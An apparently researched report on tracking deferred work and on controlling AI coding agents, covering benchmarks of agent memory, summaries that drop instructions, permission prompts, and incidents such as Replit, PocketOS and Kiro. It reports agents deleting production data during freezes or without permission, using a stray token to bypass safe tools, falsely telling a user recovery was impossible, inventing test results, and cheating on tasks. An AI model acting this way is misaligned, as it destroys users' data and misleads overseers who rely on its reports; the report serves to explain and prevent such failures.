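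Such a rule can fail if people treat it as paperwork. A contractor in a hurry could write a brief acceptance for every hazard, and a language model could write several hundred persuasive ones in an afternoon. Whoever accepts the work should therefore check a random sample of entries against the actual aircraft or database.

### Auditing a routine backlog

Most backlogs never lead to a disaster or an inquiry, so auditors have to find out whether anyone is managing them. US federal agencies keep registers, called plans of action and milestones, of weaknesses in their computer security. In 2001 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to record, for each weakness, the office responsible, the money needed, a completion date, intermediate steps and the current status. It also told them not to change the original completion date, even if the work ran late.

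Original due dates are easy to overlook but valuable. If managers can replace an old date with a new one, as they did for the foam, an item can be years late without ever appearing overdue. Suppose the hospital has 200 open items and has moved the dates of 80 of them. An auditor who sees only the current dates might find ten overdue, or 5 per cent. With the original dates, the auditor could find as many as 90 overdue, or 45 per cent.

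Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, evaluate these security programmes every year and often find overdue or incomplete entries. But the share of overdue entries is a poor target, because an agency can reduce it by closing items prematurely, setting distant deadlines or leaving new weaknesses off the register.

An audit should therefore check closed and missing items as well as open ones. The hospital could test a random sample of 60 closed items to see whether each fault was gone. If all 60 passed, the 3/n rule would put the share of false closures below about 5 per cent. It could also plant a few known faults where its agents work and count how many reached the register with an owner and a date.

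## Deferred work in code repositories and in tests of agents' memory

An auditor can sample a few dozen entries in a register, but researchers can follow hundreds of thousands of problems in code repositories, which keep every past version of a program. They find the version in which a problem first appeared and check whether the latest version still contains it. This shows how long problems last, but seldom whether anybody decided to postpone the work or whether a problem disappeared because somebody fixed it.

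### Comments that admit unfinished work

Programmers often leave comments in code about work they have put off, such as "TODO: handle expired logins". Researchers call these comments self-admitted technical debt. Technical debt is the extra work that a time-saving shortcut creates later, and it is self-admitted when a comment in the code acknowledges it. Researchers usually find such comments by searching for words like TODO, FIXME and HACK.

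In 2014 Potdar and Shihab found comments admitting to deferred work in 2.4 to 31 per cent of the files in four large open-source projects, according to *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021). *FIXME* (2022) reports that developers later removed between 26.3 and 63.5 per cent of these comments. In 2017 Maldonado and colleagues found a higher removal rate, averaging 74.4 per cent across five projects. *Wait For It* (2019) reports that the median comment lasted between 18 and 172 days, depending on the project. The average was between 82 and 613 days, because some comments stayed far longer than the rest.

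A comment can disappear without anyone doing the work it describes. A later study, also summarised in *Wait For It*, found that 20 to 50 per cent of removed comments disappeared by accident, when developers deleted the surrounding block of code. If that share applied to Maldonado's average project, developers would have deliberately removed only about 37 to 60 per cent of its comments. Deleting the code may also have removed the problem, but if somebody rewrote the same logic elsewhere, the problem could return without the comment.

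### Problems in AI-authored code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for problems whether or not anyone had admitted them. They collected 302,579 commits (recorded sets of changes) from 6,299 public repositories. Each commit carried an explicit sign, such as an AI tool's e-mail address, that one of five coding assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin) had written or helped to write it.

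The researchers ran static analysis, which searches code for problems without running it, on each changed file as it was before and after the commit. They attributed a problem to the commit only if it appeared afterwards and was on a line the commit had changed. They then searched the latest version of the repository for the same problem. Edits shift line numbers, so the researchers matched problems by type and surrounding code.

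They found 484,366 problems in 9.1 per cent of the commits, an average of more than 17 per affected commit. Most (89.3 per cent) were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never break anything. Another 6.0 per cent could make a program fail, and 4.7 per cent were security risks. Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 105,364 (22.7 per cent) were still in the code.

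Problems more than nine months old had survived about as often (22.8 per cent) as those less than three months old (21.3 per cent). If developers had removed problems at a steady pace, a smaller share of the old ones would have survived. Perhaps developers either fix a problem soon or rarely fix it at all, although the older problems also came from earlier versions of the assistants. In one project a maintainer fixed a faulty error handler within hours, while in another a reference to a nonexistent variable lasted 42 days.

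The study has no human comparison, so the 22.7 per cent should not be read as a measure of neglect. It would look good if 40 per cent of the problems in human code survived, and bad if only 10 per cent did. Liu and colleagues left out a comparison because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so any "human" group might contain AI code. The 25.6 per cent of comments that remained in Maldonado's five projects can't fill the gap, because people wrote those comments about problems they knew of, whereas software detected the problems in the AI-authored commits.

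The rate is also approximate. When two of the researchers checked 99 problems by hand, about 14 per cent were not real, and the software was wrong about whether 15 per cent had survived. It also counted a problem as resolved if somebody had deleted the file. The assistants removed old problems too. They removed slightly more code smells than they added, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

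That last result might look better beside human work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from five agents with a matched set from people. Developers later reversed 6.1 per cent of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate. The agents' code was also less likely to contain a pattern that suggests a security weakness, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 10 per cent of human pull requests had such a pattern, about 6.5 per cent of the agents' would. Neither measure shows how long problems last, because a change that nobody reverses can still contain small faults for years.

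### What developers admit about AI code

Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched public Python and JavaScript code for comments that mentioned AI tools. Of 6,540 distinct comments, 81 also described a shortcoming or unfinished work. Seventeen of the 81 (21 per cent) concerned missing or inadequate tests, compared with 2 per cent of the comments in an earlier collection by Maldonado and colleagues. Design problems accounted for 41 per cent, compared with 72 per cent in the earlier collection.

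In 34 of the comments, developers were unsure whether the AI's code was right or complete. They blamed AI for a problem in 22 comments and said it helped solve one in 19. One developer kept a text-matching function that Copilot had suggested and wrote, "I have no clue what the regex is doing".

The search could find only code labelled as AI-generated, and developers are probably more likely to add that label when they doubt the code. These comments therefore can't show how often developers accept code they do not understand. They also illustrate a weakness of using TODO notes as a register of deferred work. For example, "TODO: test this Copilot generated code" records what is missing, but has no owner, date or rule for closing it.

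### Acting on a deferred task at the right time

A note about postponed work is useful only if somebody acts on it when the time comes. Psychologists call the ability to remember to act at the right time prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested it in AI agents with a text version of Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use with people.

The test describes seven days in 80 steps. At each step the agent picks an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of its deferred tasks is due. The week includes 81 scored tasks, some due at a certain time and others after a certain event, and 11 updates that cancel or change tasks. The menu of possible actions also contains decoys. The agent must decide for itself whether to check a clock, its e-mail and nine other sources of information.

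The score is F1, the same combination of precision and recall that researchers use for impact analysis. If TP is the number of tasks the agent did when they were due, FP the number of actions it took that were not due, and FN the number of due tasks it missed, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

An agent that did 54 of the 81 tasks on time and took 27 wrong actions would score 108/162, or 67 per cent.

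Liu and Gabriel compared several set-ups on eight models. In one, the agent kept a written to-do ledger. In others it received periodic reminders to check its sources, either automatically or only if it chose to switch them on.

| Set-up | Average F1 | False alarms, eight models together | Tasks from an earlier day done on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% |
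| Optional reminders | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% |
| Automatic reminders every hour | 56.6% | 422 | 32.1% |
| Automatic reminders every half-hour | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% |

The paper's abstract attributes the 65.1 per cent figure to an agent running on GPT-5.4, but in the results tables it is the average of all eight models with optional reminders. GPT-5.4 alone scored 79.1 per cent with those reminders.

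Optional reminders score higher than the ledger overall only because of one odd result. With optional reminders, Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 42.0 to 71.9 per cent, far above the 48.5 per cent of a Qwen3 model four times its size. Without Qwen3-8B, the ledger leads by 65.0 to 64.1 per cent. Each model ran once with each set-up, always on the same simulated week, so the test can't settle which is better. The ledger's low number of false alarms is a clearer advantage.

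The ledger was also much more limited than a proper register. It was part of the agent's context, and the agent rewrote it at every step and could keep no more than five items. The instructions told the agent to keep the most urgent or likely ones, so a task due in three days could easily drop off the list. That may be why agents with a ledger did fewer of the tasks from earlier days than plain agents, although the difference was small (21 of 56 tasks, compared with 25).

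Agents did worst when they had to check a source other than the clock to know when to act. Even with half-hourly reminders, they completed only 15.8 per cent of these tasks, the highest rate of any single-agent set-up. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never checked for a library notice.

### A separate store of intentions

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a different approach on the same simulated week. The software stores each pending intention separately, with its goal, any condition for acting, and links to the messages that support it. When new information arrives, a model compares it with the relevant intentions and decides whether to act, look for more information or wait. The software removes a one-time intention after the agent acts on it.

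With the store, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score rose from 52 to 76 per cent and GPT-4o's from 48 to 70. The other three models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, also scored between 70 and 76 per cent with it. All five ran with extended reasoning switched off, and none is among the strongest models now available.

The software also gave the two Claude models advice based on the scorer's feedback after each simulated day. GPT-4o did not get this advice on the test, so its gain is better evidence that the store helped. It is less clear which part of the design produced the gain. When Bei and colleagues made the software discard its pending intentions at every new event, the Claude models' scores fell by only about two points, perhaps because the models could still read the earlier events themselves. Removing the links to supporting messages lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by more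 than eight points and more than doubled its false alarms. This suggests that a register entry should link to the log or message that gave rise to it, so that an agent can check what the entry meant.

### Knowing a fact without using it

The agents in PM-Bench have explicit tasks to do. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model gives a warning that nobody has requested. For example, a user mentions early in a conversation putting a cello in the boot of a taxi. Much later the user says "I've arrived", and the model should mention the cello. Some of the 1,265 tasks involve software, such as a security check that a developer disabled during debugging and might forget to restore.

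The researchers also ended the same conversations with a direct question, such as where the cello was. GPT-4o answered at least 98 per cent of these questions correctly, even when the conversation was 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). But as the conversations grew to that length, the share in which it gave the warning unprompted fell from over 90 per cent to under 40 per cent. It could still find the fact when asked, but often failed to connect it with what the user was doing.

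GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, did much better at its highest reasoning setting. In the original, shorter conversations it gave 98.2 per cent of the necessary warnings, and 91.6 per cent when the user's last message also contained another request. But when the user had already dealt with the danger, it stayed silent only 43.9 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for GPT-4o. Engineers would soon learn to ignore an agent that warned them about repaired faults more than half the time.

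Asking for a reminder helped a great deal. On tasks about the location or state of things, GPT-4.1 gave 57.4 per cent of the warnings when the user had only mentioned the fact, and 100 per cent when the user had asked for a reminder.

Searching the conversation for passages similar to the latest message lowered GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 60.0 to 51.6 per cent. In three of the test's five categories, more than 94 per cent of the facts had no significant word in common with the message that made them relevant. Keeping a short list of important facts always in view raised accuracy slightly, to 62.3 per cent, but also led to more false alarms. Similarly, an agent asked to speed up the hospital's Monday reports would probably not find the register's entry about the billing program by searching for similar wording, but a recorded link would show that the reports and the program use the same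 database.

### Instructions lost in summaries

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent's software usually replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model then sees only the summary, so it loses anything the summary omits for the rest of that session. An agent can recover a lost detail by rereading a file, but only if the file contains it.

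Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to suggest e-mails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted e-mails without permission afterwards. The compaction summary had left out the instruction in 28 of those 30. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 sessions.

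In wider tests, summaries kept only 17 per cent of such instructions on average. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small, and the results varied greatly. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent of the instructions, depending on the setting.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what happens when the missing text is an organisation's rule, such as a ban on sending e-mail outside the company. Seven models never broke the rules while they could see them, but did so in 30 per cent of cases after compaction. In a closer check of five of the models, they never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but did so in 38 per cent of cases when the summary had omitted it. The models mostly kept obeying rules they had learned in training, such as not disclosing private data, so they mainly broke local rules, the same kind of rule as the hospital's ban on restarts during clinic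 hours.

Newer models lose instructions too, though some lose far fewer. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two. The loss grew because each summary drew on the one before, as in the repeated handovers on Piper Alpha. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. They did so despite an explicit instruction in the summary request to include constraints.

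In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6.2 per cent of users' instructions about what to build, but 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. They argue that this happens because a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing what is off limits. For two of the models, summarising more often barely affected their scores on the programming tasks, so an organisation that checked only the finished work might not notice the lost instructions. In the runs where agents cheated, they had begun before the first summary, so the lost instructions did not start the cheating.

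### Keeping the list outside the agent

None of these experiments tested a full register of open items, and most concerned things a user had told the agent, not problems it had noticed itself. But the faulty billing program resembles the instructions that summaries tend to omit, because an agent can raise the connection limit without remembering the fault. The agent should therefore write the entry as soon as it notices the fault, because a summary may omit the fault before the agent writes its closing message.

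Storing the item outside the agent solves only part of the problem, because the agent may never open the register. The agents in PM-Bench seldom checked their other sources. The control software should therefore watch for the trigger, such as 250 connections in use, and show the agent the entry when it occurs. It should leave out unrelated entries, since frequent general reminders more than doubled the false alarms in PM-Bench.

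Standing instructions need similar protection. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy these instructions from the user's messages into a separate list. The software added the list to every summary, and over 90 per cent of the instructions survived. Chen found no loss when a rule was in the system message, which contains the operator's instructions and is not summarised. But an agent ignored a repeated instruction in 13 sessions, so the most important limits belong in its permissions.

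A register holds only the faults that people or software enter, and none of these studies measured how often agents report the faults they leave behind. The control software could add some of the unreported faults by running static analysis after every change. At the rate Liu and colleagues found, 400 changes a day would produce about 640 entries, most of them trivial. Recording only possible failures and security risks would cut that to about 68, which is still too many for one person to be responsible for. The agent would have to fix most of these before its change was merged, and the rest would go in the register.

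## Incidents in which AI agents changed or deleted live systems

Agents have also ignored instructions and destroyed data in real use. Since July 2025, people have blamed them for deleting databases, thousands of files and, in one disputed case, a finished television series. Companies have confirmed the main facts of some incidents, while other accounts come from anonymous sources or a single Reddit post. Several of the reported incidents involve confusion between the live system that customers use, called production, and the separate copies where engineers build and test software, called development and staging.

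### Replit and the code freeze

Replit sells a service that lets people create software by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, started using it in July 2025. During a freeze, when the agent should have changed nothing, it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune reported that month that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had confirmed the deletion. He wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and that this should never have been possible.

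The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he could not restore it. But the rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good. After a similar incident, the hospital should check the backup system to find out what it can recover instead of relying on the agent's answer.

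When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent said it had panicked and had destroyed "months of work", although he had used Replit for little more than a week. The agent had also been inventing data and test results, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything it has done. Its account is therefore poor evidence of why it deleted the database.

Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that Replit had no way to enforce one. Masad announced a planning-only mode, better rollback and automatic separation of development and production databases. The separation is probably the most useful of the three, because it protects production even when the user forgets to declare a freeze.

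### Kiro and an engineer's permissions

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes the previous December. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS reportedly gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and Kiro's changes did not need the second approval that such changes normally required.

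Amazon confirmed an interruption but blamed "user error", in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the same could have happened with any other tool or by hand. The fault affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's public statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

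In both accounts, somebody had too much access and no other control stopped the change. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so it presumably wasn't always mandatory before. Amazon is right that an engineer with those permissions could also have deleted the environment, but an engineer would probably have hesitated to delete a live system in order to fix it. Permissions that are safe for a cautious engineer may therefore not be safe for an agent.

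The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. The public evidence is not enough to establish what happened.

### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises Financial Times and CNBC reporting based on internal documents. An early version of one document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was written for. Dave Treadwell, the executive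 responsible for the site, wrote in a note to staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most important parts of the site.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. The denial is compatible with Treadwell's note, since the extra friction could apply to all changes to the checkout, whether written by a person or an AI.

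According to Amazon, no agent changed anything. But the outdated wiki was a failure of status accounting, and such failures matter more when agents are involved. An experienced engineer may know which wiki pages to ignore, while an agent may treat a page from 2019 as just as reliable as one from last week. The hospital's old instructions for rebuilding its database, which still list the connection limit as 100, could mislead an agent in the same way. Amazon also said its systems had let the engineer's mistake affect more than it should have, so better documentation would have been only part of the remedy.

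### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This is the best documented of the deletions because both PocketOS and Railway, the company that hosted the database, have published accounts.

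*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an agent that was doing a routine task in staging when it found that two credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway's servers. It needed a token, a code that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage website addresses, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent Railway a single command, which took nine seconds to wipe the volume that held the production data.

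Railway's engineer confirms most of this in Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a command sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway had built the safeguard for people and left it out of the route that agents tend to use. The gap had already caused trouble. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for the return of data deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent. (Nothing in the exchange suggests that an agent was responsible.)

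Crane and Railway disagree about which tokens were available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete power over the account. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, including some restricted to one project or environment, but the website did not make the choice obvious. Those restrictions might not have helped, because a token for managing production's web addresses has to work in production. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web addresses.

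They also disagree about backups. Crane said that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so both were lost, and that his latest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. Either way, PocketOS could not access its Railway backups when it needed them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Customers were arriving at rental companies to collect cars, and Crane was helping the companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

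Railway eventually restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Many early accounts describe a permanent loss because Crane published his account before the recovery. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Crane had contacted the company within ten minutes of the deletion, so even an hour's delay would have saved his data. A business that closes for the weekend would need more than 48 hours, because the delay for a deletion on Friday afternoon, when this one happened, would end on Sunday afternoon.

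The delay protects volumes and whole projects, but not the data inside a running database. *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad) describes a customer who deleted a database's contents with a command run inside the database. A reply on Railway's forum explained that this was a very different case. An agent with full access to the hospital's appointments database could delete all the data without touching the disk that holds it.

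### Live data mistaken for something disposable

In three other cases from 2026, the agent or its tools seem to have confused live data with data they could safely delete.

In February, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to AWS. He wanted the website to share infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, his site for online courses. Claude had advised against sharing, according to Tom's Hardware, but he thought two separate setups were not worth the cost. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish real infrastructure from duplicates it could delete. The agent ran Terraform, which removed the course site's network, servers, database and automatic snapshots. Two and a half years of data were at risk until AWS restored a snapshot, according to the AI Incident Database.

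Automation that should only have cleaned up duplicates erased Grigorev's site, an accident he has described openly in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He had let the agent produce a Terraform plan and apply it without reviewing it himself, as a passage quoted in dsr12's discussion thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026) shows. Reading the plan might not have saved the site, but a person who checked what Terraform was about to destroy would have had a good chance of noticing the database.

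In July a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair faults. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post, the agent used a tool that compares two versions of a database's structure. The tool needs a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds each time, and the agent gave it the address of the production database. This reset all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared because the files used for rebuilding were out of date. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources.

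The command's name, "migrate diff", suggests a harmless comparison, so control software that classified commands by name might have allowed it as read-only. A credential without write access to production would have blocked it regardless of its name. Unlike Replit's agent, this one told the developer unprompted that it had destroyed the database and was to blame.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that in September another developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletions to the agent's mishandling of junctions, links that make a folder stored elsewhere look as if it were inside the current one. While rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, the agent treated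 them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The deletions also damaged the project's version history, and the developer had no copy on another machine.

These mistakes are failures of configuration identification. In each case, a correct record of which system was which would have helped only if the agent or its tools had checked it before deleting anything. The hospital could keep its test database on a separate machine with separate credentials, so that a command with the wrong address would return an error instead of emptying a database.

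### The missing Swedish television series

In the most recent and least certain case, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported in October 2026 that an agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on 22 November. According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, the newspaper's sources said the deletion happened after the production company, Mastiff, gave the agent access to a server. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the series to 2027.

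Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4 investigated the deletion. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that the cause was "the human factor" and not an AI agent acting independently. Her statement does not rule out a badly instructed agent, as Landymore notes, but it does not confirm that an agent was involved. A working backup would have saved the edit regardless of who or what deleted it, but Lindqvist said that the backup had failed, so editors would have to cut the whole series again from the raw footage, which survived.

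### Controls that might have prevented the losses

The table lists the control most likely to have prevented each loss, assuming that the published account is right.

| Case | Basis of the account | What would probably have stopped it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | User's posts; company confirmed the deletion | Separate credentials for development, or an enforced freeze | Rollback worked |
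| Kiro, December 2025 | Anonymous staff; Amazon confirms an outage and excessive permissions | Narrower permissions, or a second approver | Service returned after a reported 13 hours |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Owner's own account | A correct record of what was live, or a person checking what Terraform would destroy | AWS restored a snapshot |
| Amazon retail, March 2026 | Internal documents; Amazon's statement | An up-to-date wiki, for the one incident involving AI | No data loss reported |
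| PocketOS, April 2026 | Customer and hosting company | A token limited to web addresses, or delayed deletion | Hosting company restored the data within days |
| Personal website, July 2026 | One Reddit post | Read-only access to production | Partial, from backups and other sources |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | One deleted Reddit post | Permission to delete only inside the test folder | No remote backup |
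| Television edit, October 2026 | Anonymous sources; broadcaster disputes the agent's role | Unknown | Backup failed; raw footage survived |

Narrower credentials or permissions appear in five of the eight rows. They work even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing, while a second approver depends more on what the request says. The agent at PocketOS later said it thought it was deleting a staging volume. If it had described the request that way, a colleague might well have approved it. The control software should therefore look up the volume's real contents and show them to the approver.

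An enforced freeze would have stopped the Replit deletion, but most of the other agents were doing routine work when nobody had reason to declare one. A tested backup can limit the disruption from a deletion to a few hours, although it cannot prevent the deletion. Testing matters because the television company had a backup that did not work and PocketOS had backups it could not reach.

Like accident inquiries, these judgements start from failures, and many organisations have probably given agents broad permissions without any trouble so far.

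### Instructed rules and enforced rules

The operators of several of these agents thought they had already forbidden the action. Their rules, such as Lemkin's freeze, were instructions, which influence what a model decides to do. Software outside the model applies enforced rules, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, so they take effect whatever the model decides.

PocketOS had two sets of instructions, Cursor's own and the project's. Afterwards the agent quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user had asked for them. Git stores versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent arguably broke the rule's purpose but not its wording. No list of forbidden actions will be complete, and an agent has to infer what the list implies about actions it leaves out. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and that the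 limits belong in the tokens and in the systems that carry out deletions.

Instructions are still worth having, because they take little effort to write and agents follow them most of the time. But an agent that makes many changes has many chances to break them. Suppose the hospital's agent makes 400 changes a day, one in 100 offers a shortcut that the instructions forbid, and the agent avoids the shortcut 99.9 per cent of the time. It will break a rule on average once every 250 days, because 400 × 0.01 × 0.001 is 0.004 a day. That rate may be acceptable for a file-naming rule, but not for one that protects the only copy of the patient records.

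Enforced rules also fail, usually because someone has set them too loosely or left a way around them. Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on an enforced limit, a role with the wrong settings. Crane also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the product's Plan Mode, which should have restricted the agent to reading until the user approved a plan. An agent had deleted files after the user told it to run nothing.

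A fixed set of tools protects a system only if the agent can find no other credentials. The agent at PocketOS did its damage by finding a token and bypassing the tools that Railway had designed to be safe, and another agent could do the same if somebody leaves a powerful token on the same computer. Abdelwahab therefore claims too much when he writes that one of Railway's remedies, a connection that offers agents a fixed set of tools, makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

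Crane proposes requiring a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent to a person's phone. Requiring someone to type "DELETE" would help against an accidental click, but an agent can type the word as easily as it can send the command. Confirmations should also be rare enough that people still read them.

The hospital can find out which of its rules are enforced by trying to break them. On a copy of the system, an engineer could use the agent's credentials to try to delete a database, restart a machine during clinic hours and change the agent's permissions. If an attempt succeeds, nothing prevents that action except perhaps an instruction to the agent. The engineer should repeat the test after every change to the agent's tools or credentials. Each way of performing an action should be tested separately, because Railway's website and its API had different rules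 for the same deletion.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

People publish incidents that are dramatic or that they want help with. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, for example, a user describes losing about 240 gigabytes after asking OpenAI's Codex to move some source code to another disk. People rarely post about the many times an agent moved files correctly. But companies have good reasons to keep their accidents quiet, so the published cases may be only a small share of all incidents.

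Collections of such reports are larger but also omit how often agents worked without causing damage. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera, which sells a product for controlling agents, advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The rate of damage would be one in 1,000 changes if those cases came from 188,000 changes, but one in 10 million if they came from 1.88 billion. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), several developers reported unauthorised deletions by the model, which OpenAI had warned about. Judging how dangerous the model was would require knowing how many others used it without losing anything.

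A comparison with people is also missing. Engineers deleted production databases by accident long before agents existed, and Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Testing whether they are would require counts of similar changes made with and without the tools.

The reports may also assign blame wrongly, since users may prefer to blame the agent and suppliers may prefer to blame the user. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that many people online blamed Crane after he accused Cursor and Railway. A complete record of commands, credentials and approvals would settle some of these disputes, but outsiders rarely see one.

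An organisation can learn more from its own records if they include failed attempts. If the hospital's agent made 100,000 changes in 250 days and the control software blocked 20 forbidden deletions, the hospital would know, without having lost any data, that the agent attempts a forbidden deletion about once in every 5,000 changes. It could then check whether that rate changes after it switches to a new model or rewrites the agent's instructions.

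## How people and software review agents' changes: field data and experiments

People can stop an agent's bad change when the agent asks permission to run a command, or later when it submits finished code in a pull request. Evidence published in 2026 suggests that they often miss both chances. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, people refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. In one count, most pull requests from agents had no recorded human review. Software caught far more of the dangerous commands in the experiment, but it did much worse in an independent test with ambiguous tasks.

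### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask its user by default before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. Like the approval rates of change boards, these figures do not show how carefully anyone read the requests. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some of the difference is to be expected, since users may reject a plan because they dislike it, even if it isn't dangerous. It may also be easier to think about one plan for a whole task than about the fortieth command.

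Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands, and these rules were often broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Both settings give the agent more authority, and usually one person chooses them to reduce interruptions.

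People also approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

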